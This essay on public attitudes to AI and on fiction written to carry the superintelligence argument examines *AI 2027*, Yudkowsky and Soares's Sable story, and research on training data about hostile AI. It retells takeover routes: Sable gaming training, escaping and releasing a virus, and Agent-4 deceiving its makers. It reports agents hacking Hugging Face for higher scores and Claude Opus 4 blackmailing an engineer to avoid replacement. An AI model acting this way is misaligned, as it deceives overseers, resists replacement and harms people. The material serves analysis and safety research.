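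In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then asked 1,078 people in Britain about all eight ideas. Respondents said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, and rated it on two ten-point scales, from concerned to excited and from unlikely to likely. The table counts only responses in the three points at the relevant end of each scale.

| Idea | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
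|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Immortality:** medicine so good that we live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| **Inhumanity:** bodies so enhanced that we are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| **Ease:** computers do more of our daily tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| **Obsolescence:** machines replace us in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| **Gratification:** AI as the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
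| **Alienation:** we prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| **Dominance:** smarter weapons for our armed forces | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| **Uprising:** computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Even two of the hopes worried more people than they excited. Respondents seem to have seen the drawbacks of a perfect artificial friend without prompting. Obsolescence was the best-known idea and tied with alienation as the most worrying. Years later, messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction in the American MaxDiff test. However, the obsolescence question mentioned relationships as well as work, so it overlapped with alienation.

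The figures for uprising come from respondents who read only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", with no mention of robots, rebellion or death. They are easy to misread as belief in a robot war. Someone who thought computers were likely to become more powerful than us had accepted something like the first step of the existential-risk argument and might have rejected the rest.

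The survey also provides little evidence of where people got these ideas. When Cave and colleagues asked respondents to describe AI to a friend, 25 per cent of the 622 answers mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of those named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because the question contained its title, and two named *The Terminator*. People can forget where they picked up an idea, so fiction may have had more influence than these counts suggest. But poorer and less educated respondents were less likely to know the uprising idea (39 per cent against 47), which surprised the researchers because British tabloids often illustrate AI stories with a Terminator.

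About 62 per cent of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" This feeling was unrelated to which of the eight ideas people had heard. Respondents blamed companies, governments and their own lack of expertise more often than dystopian films.

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, including "AI considers humans as a threat". The public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did. Films may be part of the reason, but the study didn't test their influence, and people who have chosen to work on AI have other reasons to think well of it.

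### The stories experts miss

In interviews in the summer of 2020, Chubb and colleagues asked 25 academics who study AI or its future which stories about AI dominate and which are missing. The interviewees most often cited *The Terminator* as an influence on the public, followed by HAL. They complained that stories present AI either as a threat or as a cure for everything. One said that the future would be "more like Google than like The Terminator".

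The interviewees most missed stories about ordinary life. AI was already used in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, which storytellers seldom depict. "A lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories," one interviewee said. Others wanted stories about art, health care, teaching and social justice, with a wider range of characters and writers. One asked how differently people would feel about AI if their first AI story had been *WALL-E*, in which a small robot tidies up an abandoned Earth.

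The study is based on interviews with experts, so it records their beliefs about the public rather than the public's own views. Some of those experts' confident claims now look dated. Almost all of them said that superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one dismissed the threat to jobs and to humanity as nonsense because "none of these systems can do anything like what most humans can do", two years before ChatGPT appeared. They also thought that talk of superintelligence distracted people from pressing problems, but Hoes and Gilardi's later experiments on headlines did not confirm this. Their complaint about missing stories doesn't depend on either belief, because people who know AI only from disaster films have little idea of what it does now, whether or not it later becomes dangerous.

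### Films and presidents

According to the Royal Society's report, stories also affect policy, because politicians are influenced by them or respond to voters who are. This is informed opinion, based on discussions at four workshops. The better-known cases of stories affecting policy involve American presidents.

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The computer is not malicious and is only trying to win. Ronald Reagan watched the film the weekend it came out. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), he asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether something like that could really happen, and heard a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 he signed a directive on the security of government computers. This is the strongest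 of the anecdotes, because the film prompted a specific question that led to an inquiry. But the screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer who had been warning about computer security since the 1960s, so the film was partly passing on an expert's warning. Reagan also took the film as a lesson about hackers and did not set out to regulate AI.

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, reached about 100 million Americans in November 1983. Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He later signed a major arms treaty with the Soviet Union, but the film may not have been the reason, since he had disliked nuclear weapons for years and officials briefed him on the real plans for nuclear war that same autumn. Researchers who surveyed the public before and after the broadcast broadly found that the film made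 people think about nuclear war more but changed few opinions on arms policy. Heavy publicity also reached people who didn't watch, which makes any effect harder to detect. Still, the film's reputation for changing public opinion is stronger than the evidence.

Forty years later, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI that tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reporters often repeat this as the origin of the executive order of October 2023, but Reed's wording leaves open that Biden was already worried. His staff had been working on AI for months, and much of the order dealt with immediate harms.

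The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* contains even weaker evidence of fiction's influence. In it, Dihal reports that a US Navy document cited Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which shows only that someone in the Navy had read or heard of him. She finds the citation "slightly terrifying" because Asimov invented the laws as a storytelling device, and many of his plots involve the laws going wrong.

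Of these cases, only *The Day After* has data on what viewers thought, and those data are the least dramatic part of the film's history. The other cases suggest that a film can prompt a powerful person to ask a question when officials already have an answer ready.

### Why campaigners use the Terminator and disown it

A campaigner with 30 seconds on television can save time by mentioning The Terminator and be sure that viewers will picture an AI that wants people dead. Journalists will probably bring the film up anyway, since the Royal Society found it was the British media's favourite image for stories about AI safety. The Society suggests that researchers use such films as a starting point, and point to their obvious implausibility to introduce a more accurate account.

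But viewers who picture the film will also picture its mistakes. Someone who expects a robot army can answer that nobody is building one, or that soldiers would beat it. Someone who thinks Skynet's self-awareness caused the war can point out that chatbots aren't conscious, as some of the Americans who rejected the extinction statement did. Sceptics can dismiss the subject as science fiction, although few people in that survey did. Critics who care more about immediate harms, such as Cave and colleagues, worry that the image makes people think of "gun-toting killer robots" rather than biased algorithms.

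Saying that the danger is "not like the Terminator" reminds audiences of the film's metal skeleton without giving them another image to replace it. Speakers do better to keep the one part of the film that fits, the operators who try to switch the system off too late, and to say plainly that the rest is wrong. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, needs less correction, though younger audiences may not know the film. Some campaigners have written their own stories, which can present the argument accurately but, like Hollywood films, are not evidence that an AI takeover will happen.

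Since July 2026, campaigners have also had a real example of software causing harm in pursuit of a goal, without any robots. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were only trying to get a better score. Nobody died, and while a film can show a whole catastrophe, the incident is only weak evidence that one is coming.

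## Stories written to carry the argument about superintelligence

Hollywood writers start with a plot and fit any argument about AI around it, whereas campaigners and researchers who write fiction start with the argument and look for events that would make each premise feel natural. To illustrate the premise that training may produce goals nobody intended, they write about a program that does its job well but secretly pursues a different goal. To show that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources, they include a theft or a clever investment. A short fable can stop after one premise, but in a longer story the writer has to choose between events that the argument leaves open, and those choices can mislead readers.

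### Fables

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a flock of sparrows decides that an owl would make a useful servant. Only Scronkfinkle, a bad-tempered, one-eyed sparrow, suggests working out how to tame an owl before bringing one home. Most of the flock flies off to look for an owl egg. A few stay behind to study taming and find it very hard without an owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle.

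Bostrom's fable of the sparrows and the owl is about doing things in the wrong order, and it fairly acknowledges the difficulty of studying how to control something that doesn't exist yet. Readers already know that owls eat small birds, so Bostrom can assume the owl is dangerous, and with it the premise of misalignment, without arguing for either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" (2008) responds to the view that an AI shut in a box, with little information about the outside world, could do no harm. The story puts humanity in the AI's position. In a world where the average person is as clever as today's gifted minority, people notice the stars flickering in a pattern and work out that it is a message from slow-thinking beings outside their universe, who are simulating them. From a little data, they deduce a good deal about those beings' world. They hide how much they know and act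 through the beings' computer network before anyone outside notices.

Most readers will side with the prisoners, which makes it easier to see how a faster mind might treat its slower keepers. But Yudkowsky decides how much the scraps of data reveal. In real science, several theories often fit the same observations, and scientists have to run slow experiments to choose between them. The prisoners also want to be free, as people would, but an AI system might not want that.

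### Routes to a takeover

Other stories show how software could gain power without a body. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company. Its AI, Prometheus, earns money from small online jobs, then makes films and designs products that the team sells through other companies. The team buys news channels, influences elections and eventually runs the world. Each stage uses a kind of business that already exists. But Prometheus obeys its owners throughout, so this is a story about a few people with too much power. Tegmark turns to misalignment later in the book, in alternative versions where Prometheus escapes, in one case by imitating a team member's dead wife.

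"It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, is a story about misalignment whose title alludes to Clippy, the paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Word. A routine experiment at a technology company produces a model that concludes that taking over the world could earn it an enormous reward, and then takes over. Gwern links many of the steps to real machine learning papers, so a sceptical reader can check that the techniques exist. The links make these steps more believable, but they don't show that a program could use all the techniques in sequence without failing.

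In Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player takes the role of the machine. The game begins with a button that makes one paperclip, and the player goes on to set prices, buy wire and add processors. Good deeds, such as curing cancer, earn people's trust, which allows the player to add more computing power. Later the player releases hypnotic drones, humans disappear from the game, and production continues until all the matter in the universe is paperclips. Without being told to seek power, players buy processors because they help, and so discover instrumental convergence for themselves. The game assumes the argument's earlier premise, that the machine would have such a goal, since it offers no other goal and players of such games already want the number to go up.

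Two short films show how much a story's purpose affects its shape. In *Slaughterbots* (2017), which the Future of Life Institute made with Stuart Russell, palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find people and kill them. Campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. The drones do what their owners want, so the film is about misuse, which the treaty it promotes would address. Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom* (2024), which won the institute's competition for creative work on superintelligence, is about television writers who must make a superintelligence their next villain. They keep trying to give it human motives and a convenient weakness, and a newcomer who knows about AI explains why it needs neither. This works well as a way to answer the audience's objections, though Shepherd controls how much the objectors know.

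### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devote three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to the most detailed takeover story in a popular book. A company called Galvanic trains Sable, an AI that has long-term memory and thinks better when it runs on more chips. Sable does most of its reasoning in a form people can't read. Before releasing it, Galvanic has it work on famous unsolved math problems for 16 hours on 200,000 chips.

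Training has left Sable with aims that Galvanic didn't intend. During the run, it realizes that more resources would serve those aims and that further training might change them, so it shapes its answers so that the next round of training will preserve its plans. Galvanic then releases Sable to businesses. Its copies secretly cooperate, and one escapes Galvanic's control. It acquires money, computing power and human helpers, many of whom don't know who they work for.

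Sable later releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The survivors, desperate for treatments, give AI more computing power, and they use robots to replace the workers they have lost. Eventually Sable makes itself far more intelligent and no longer needs people, who die as it uses the planet for other purposes.

| Event | Premise it illustrates | What the plot takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
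| Sable thinks better with more chips | AI can exceed human ability | The extra ability extends to planning and deceit as well as mathematics |
| It has aims that Galvanic didn't intend | Misalignment | The aims conflict with human welfare, and all the copies share them |
| It protects its aims, escapes and gathers resources | Instrumental convergence | It judges the risk worth taking, and nobody catches it |
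| The virus makes people depend on AI | Humans lose control | The virus works as planned, and governments don't find out who made it |
| Sable uses up the planet | People die as a side effect | None of its aims gives it a reason to leave people what they need |

The second row matters most. A novelist can decide that Sable wants the wrong things, but someone arguing that AI is dangerous has to show that a real system probably would. Yudkowsky and Soares make that case elsewhere in the book. Readers who finish the story convinced that misalignment is likely have drawn that conclusion from something the plot assumes.

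Yudkowsky and Soares say that real events would differ from the story, because nobody can predict the moves of a more intelligent opponent. On that view, the story only has to help people who can't imagine any route from a computer program to extinction, and one fictional example is enough for that. But few people seem to have this difficulty. Hardly any of the Americans who told Rethink Priorities why they rejected the extinction statement mentioned AI's lack of a physical form. Many more thought that AI wouldn't cause extinction, or wouldn't do so yet, and a story that begins with a dangerous AI gives them little reason to reconsider.

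### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky warned against learning from stories long before he wrote Sable's story. In a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", he complained that people who discussed AI kept bringing up *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* as though they were historical cases. Unlike events in history, events in a film happen because a writer chose them, usually to please an audience. Asking whether AI will turn out "like *The Terminator*" also singles out one of a vast number of possibilities for no good reason, and makes it hard to give the others proper attention.

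He thought even a careful writer couldn't avoid the problem, because a storyteller has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over several. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero has a 30 per cent chance of carrying a titanium sword, a 20 per cent chance of carrying an iron crowbar, and a 50 per cent chance of carrying something else.

The objection applies to Sable as much as to Skynet. Yudkowsky can answer that Sable is an illustration and that, unlike most film-makers, he makes the argument separately, in other chapters. That answer depends on readers keeping the story and the argument apart, and research on narrative transportation suggests they often don't.

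### Ten likely steps

Each event a writer adds makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as told. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland that year and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although every future with both events also includes the break in relations.

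Suppose a takeover story has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so a reader who finds every step very likely should still expect the whole story not to happen. With 20 such steps, the chance falls to about 12 per cent.

Campaigners can reasonably reply that humanity could die out without that particular story coming true, because many routes may lead to the same end. A thief is unlikely to climb through a particular house's bathroom window on a Tuesday, but the house may still be likely to be burgled. If there were 20 independent routes to an AI takeover, each with a 3 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 46 per cent (1 − 0.97²⁰).

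The reply fails when the routes share a doubtful step. Suppose all 20 need an AI system that is willing to sacrifice people to its goals, and there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone builds one. Each route can still have a 3 per cent chance overall, if it has a 30 per cent chance of working once such a system exists. But the total is just under 10 per cent, and extra routes can never raise it above 10 per cent. Nearly all the misalignment stories have this form. Replacing Sable's virus with drones or hacked power stations adds a route, but doesn't address the doubt that Sable would want to hurt anybody.

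Optimists can make the same reply, because anyone who counts the ways to lose also has to count the ways to be saved. Engineers might notice the deception, a rival system might expose it, or a government might shut the project down after a smaller accident.

### *AI 2027*

Adding dates to a story makes it even less probable, but it lets people check the forecast while there is time to learn from it. This is one of the reasons given for the best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which was published online on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. He wrote the story with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen, the student Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander, a popular blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable.

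Kokotajlo had already published a year-by-year account of the near future, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. In it he foresaw American limits on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says that someone who didn't check the date could mistake the 2021 account for a somewhat garbled history of the years that followed.

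The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would follow from the last, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 readers. According to the text, the goal was "predictive accuracy", and the scenario is not a recommendation.

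The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses each AI to speed up research on the next. By early 2026, Agent-1 has made its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace. Meanwhile, China brings its AI researchers together and plans to steal OpenBrain's models. The story introduces misalignment through the Spec, a document of rules for the models. OpenBrain can train its models to recite the Spec and reason about it, but cannot check whether they have adopted it or only learned to appear to.

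Later in 2027, researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide what to do. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears China. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, which wins everyone's trust and reaches a secret understanding with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restrains Agent-4 and brings in outside experts, who build safer systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and grows rich, though a small group holds enormous power.

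The team wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same start, so the two endings don't represent equal chances. The fork helps with a problem that Witte's model would predict, because it shows readers a decision that people could make differently. But a small committee of insiders makes that decision, and most readers will never sit on one.

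### Who read it

According to the AI Futures Project's own round-up, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, and 166,000 watched a long interview about the story. Chinese websites also covered it, one under a headline about humans becoming background characters in a video game.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, reached many more people by turning the scenario into a documentary-style video, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence". *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (ChanaMessinger, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the video had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing. That averages a little over nine minutes per view, so much of the audience probably left before the end. Critics complained that the video left out important caveats, a likely result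 of turning a long text with footnotes into something people will watch.

The most prominent political reader of *AI 2027* is the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, who says he has read it, according to 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says he mentioned it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China. That context is awkward because the committee in the story makes the fatal choice under pressure from the race with China. A politician can remember the story's rivalry without its warning, and these reports don't show that the scenario changed any policy.

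### What critics said about the modelling

Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction, which nobody involved would deny. Other critics dealt with the forecasts behind it.

Steve Newman, a software engineer and blogger, objected to the story's pace. The team estimated that human researchers working without AI would need about a hundred years to reach superintelligence, but had AI do it in about a year, with a speed-up of about 250 times. Newman pointed to Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the slowest part of a job limits how much faster the whole job can go. For research to go 250 times faster, the parts that can't speed up must have taken less than 0.4 per cent (1 ÷ 250) of the original time. Newman expected at least one part to take longer than that.

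The team endorsed a reply by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that an AI better than the best human researchers could, by definition, do anything they could, so it would never have to wait for a person to do a task. His argument doesn't cover experiments that take a fixed amount of computing, which he accepted could be very important.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, found that part of the timing model barely depended on its starting point, because its curve was so steep that even a very primitive system would reach human-level AI within a few years. The team admitted that it had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way", but said that it had relied more on a second model, which was less affected. The team later found an error in a graph it had published.

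Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked why Agent-4 does nothing in *AI 2027* when researchers catch it, since such a clever system would have foreseen the danger. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had thought of it himself, but kept the plot because there were a few ways it might make sense, for example if Agent-4 were brilliant at research but poor at office politics. He added that readers could take the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, admired the scenario but thought only the race ending was realistic, because the slowdown ending, in which people survive, relied on "wildly optimistic miracles".

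### A forecast that marks its own work

The AI Futures Project has published grades for its scenario, AI 2027, which writers of fiction and most forecasters never do. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
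| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company ahead of its rivals by | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are combined. The team averaged the category scores because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it didn't want that subject to dominate. A simple average of the individual predictions is 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. Averaging by category is reasonable, and it made the scenario look worse, so a wish to look accurate can't explain the choice.

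By August 2026 the grade had risen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo used 75 per cent. Part of the rise may come from a change of method, because the team dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 coding scores, which had done badly. The scenario's chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong, since China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects.

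The AI Futures Project reported in August that its biggest predictive error was about the public salience of AI. It had predicted that in 2027 about 4 per cent of Americans would name AI when the polling company Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. It chose a low number because the results of such polls hardly change, but the survey had shown no progress towards it. The project wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure, because AI did seem to be much more on people's minds. The scenario also has 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington in late 2026, while PauseAI's record march in London drew about 300.

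These grades provide little evidence about the danger. They cover revenue, computing power and test scores, which all come before the part where an AI called Agent-4 deceives its makers. The scenario could be right about all of them and still be wrong about Agent-4. Readers who hear that *AI 2027* is "on track" may think this applies to the ending too.

### The date moves back to 2027

The scenario's title also caused trouble, because 2027 was the team's single most likely year for human-level AI when the scenario came out, but the members' medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to arrive, were later. The team explains the difference with arithmetic much like that of the ten steps. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30 per cent chance of happening. A writer who picks the most likely event at every turn will leave out all three.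 But if they are independent, there is a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one of them happens and delays AI, so a story made only of likely events will tend to put AI's arrival too early.

Few readers understood the distinction, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining it. When its members published later dates around the turn of the year, HotNews.ro ran a headline saying that the expert had changed his mind. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) told business readers that human-level AI was now likely between 2029 and 2032.

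The forecast dates then moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, though Lifland's was still January 2030.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that scores on a set of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. It also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took these estimates to mean that AI was progressing about 1.7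 times as fast as it otherwise would, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. All the contributors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to the best human research team in the world, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. They called for a pause across the industry, followed by an international agreement.

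This puts a lot of weight on one report. METR got a range of 1.1 to 2.9 when it tried other assumptions about how hard the tests were, and it introduced the 80 per cent figure with the words "We guess". *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that the public version of the report also leaves out the evidence for one of its main conclusions, that growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. The team's own model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. That may mean the world has changed or the model was poor. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the expected outcome.

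Kokotajlo wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger. For campaigners, the episode shows the benefits and risks of naming a year. The date made people pay attention and let them check the forecast, but within 12 months the press had reported first that Kokotajlo was backing down and then that he had been right to worry. Either report could turn out to be wrong by the end of 2027.

### Do these stories change anyone's mind?

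Views and visits measure how many people a story reached, but there is much less evidence that it persuaded them. One viewer who had already read *AI 2027* told 80,000 Hours that the video affected them more than the text had. Another wrote online of feeling dread and a sense that "there's nothing I can do", which is close to what Witte would expect when a threat comes without a remedy. People who post comments are not a representative sample of viewers.

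The closest experiments, Noah Wilson's pilot and Severin Field's survey of experts, used other texts. Wilson's short story did best on average with members of the public, and Field's vivid passage left experts unmoved. These results fit the guess that stories work better on newcomers than on specialists, but both studies were too small to support it firmly.

A proper test would be inexpensive. Researchers could give one group the Sable chapters, a second group the chapters that argue the same case, and a third group an unrelated story, then question everyone again a month later. They should ask about each premise separately, because a story might convince people that an AI could escape but leave them just as doubtful that it would want to. They should also ask about details that appear only in the plot, such as a virus that causes cancer. Readers who come to think such a virus is a likely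 weapon have generalised from fictional evidence, even if the rest of what they learned is sound.

### Hopeful stories

Some writers use fiction to make a good future believable. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute offered $100,000 in prizes for accounts of the year 2045 in which advanced AI has existed for at least five years and the world is a good place to live. Entrants had to supply a timeline and short stories about ordinary days. The rules in effect assumed an answer to the hardest question, whether anyone would solve or avoid misalignment, so the entries could show what futures people might want but not how likely those futures were.

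Kokotajlo's team tried to fill that gap with *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. It describes an international agreement in which the United States and China slow AI development and check each other's compliance. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen said the plan would stretch development that might otherwise take a single year over "maybe a decade or so". Unlike *AI 2027*, it openly recommends a course of action. It is also meant to supply the response efficacy that frightening messages about AI often lack, and Johanna's results for her hopeful article give some reason to think this approach could persuade people.

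The story has the same weakness as Sable's, though. Its governments keep their promises because the plot requires it, as it requires Galvanic's security to fail in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. A reader who doubts that China and the United States would honour such a deal will want to know how inspectors could count chips or detect cheating, and can find that only in the supporting research.

Wennerberg instead objects that the ending he quotes is oddly similar to the version where everybody dies, because both build up to one overwhelming event. In the quoted ending, friends hold an "End Of The World Party" with champagne in late 2040, on the night that people finally let superintelligence loose, and then fall asleep to dream of an unknown future. He notes that the website's "Plan S", in which people simply don't build superintelligence, gets only a few short paragraphs, and he suspects that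 people who write about the apocalypse rather enjoy it.

A future in which people shut down a technology and go on with their lives makes a dull story. MIRI wants something close to that future, at least until someone knows how to build a superintelligence safely, but its best-known writers chose to write about Sable, a fictional AI that wipes out humanity.

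## Whether stories about hostile AI affect AI systems

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about Sable for human readers, but companies also train language models on public text that includes such stories, along with film summaries, news reports and research papers about AI deceiving or attacking people. If a model learns from this text how an AI behaves, the warnings may make it more likely to deceive or attack people.

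Alex Turner, the safety researcher who spoke in New Delhi, discussed this possibility in a March 2025 essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he noticed that the misconduct researchers were finding in AI systems closely matched what people had already predicted online. Those people may simply have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the predictions may have got into the training data and the models learned from them. Turner called the last explanation "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real.

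### From a story to a model's behaviour

The mechanism has four steps:

1. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. To predict a story well, it has to predict what the characters will do, including the computers.
2. When somebody then tells the model that it is an AI, it draws on what it has learned about AIs. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.
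3. In post-training, the company trains the model on sample conversations and rewards good answers, which gives it a more particular character. This can override what it learned earlier, but may leave gaps where the company supplied no examples.
4. In a test that resembles a thriller and falls into one of those gaps, the model may do what an AI in a thriller would do.

A similar effect has appeared in a commercial system. Anthropic reported in 2025 that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because it had learned from transcripts the researchers had published. This suggests that nonfiction about deceptive AI can cause the problem too. Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove the behaviour.

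### Varying the text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training four language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Each model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and learned from about 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

One model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL, or about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the data and imitated research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries. In these documents an AI faces a high-stakes choice, and it behaves badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

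The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before post-training.

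| Text about AI in the training data | Situations the documents covered | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even in new situations. The evidence that text about hostile AI does harm is weaker. Extra text about misaligned AI raised the misalignment score by six points in the situations it covered and did not raise it in others. A model answering at random would score 50 per cent, so a score of 51 looks more like random choice than a preference for betrayal. The researchers also trained each model only once, because training is expensive, so part of the six-point difference could be chance.

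The second model's result supports Turner's idea better, since the model chose fewer misaligned answers after the researchers removed text that most models are trained on. But the blocklist removed most discussion of AI, friendly or hostile, so the result doesn't show that hostile stories, let alone fictional ones, caused the misaligned answers.

All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned answer 34 per cent of the time, and the one with extra text about well-behaved AI did so 9 per cent of the time. The gap between them had narrowed from 36 points to 25. The model with extra text about misaligned AI scored better than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what the hypothesis suggests. Tice and colleagues think that a model may be easier to train out of bad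 behaviour if it has already learned to recognise it. But when they added the hostile text only towards the end of pretraining, they found increases in misaligned answers that lasted through post-training.

These results come from multiple-choice answers by models too small to carry out a complicated deception. The models' post-training also left out several methods that leading companies use, so the effect might be smaller in those companies' products.

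### Anthropic and the blackmail test

Most people who have heard that stories about hostile AI may affect AI systems probably heard it from Anthropic. In 2025 the company tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional firm (Fortune, 2025). The firm's emails showed that another AI was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports blackmail rates of up to 96 per cent among the company's earlier models.

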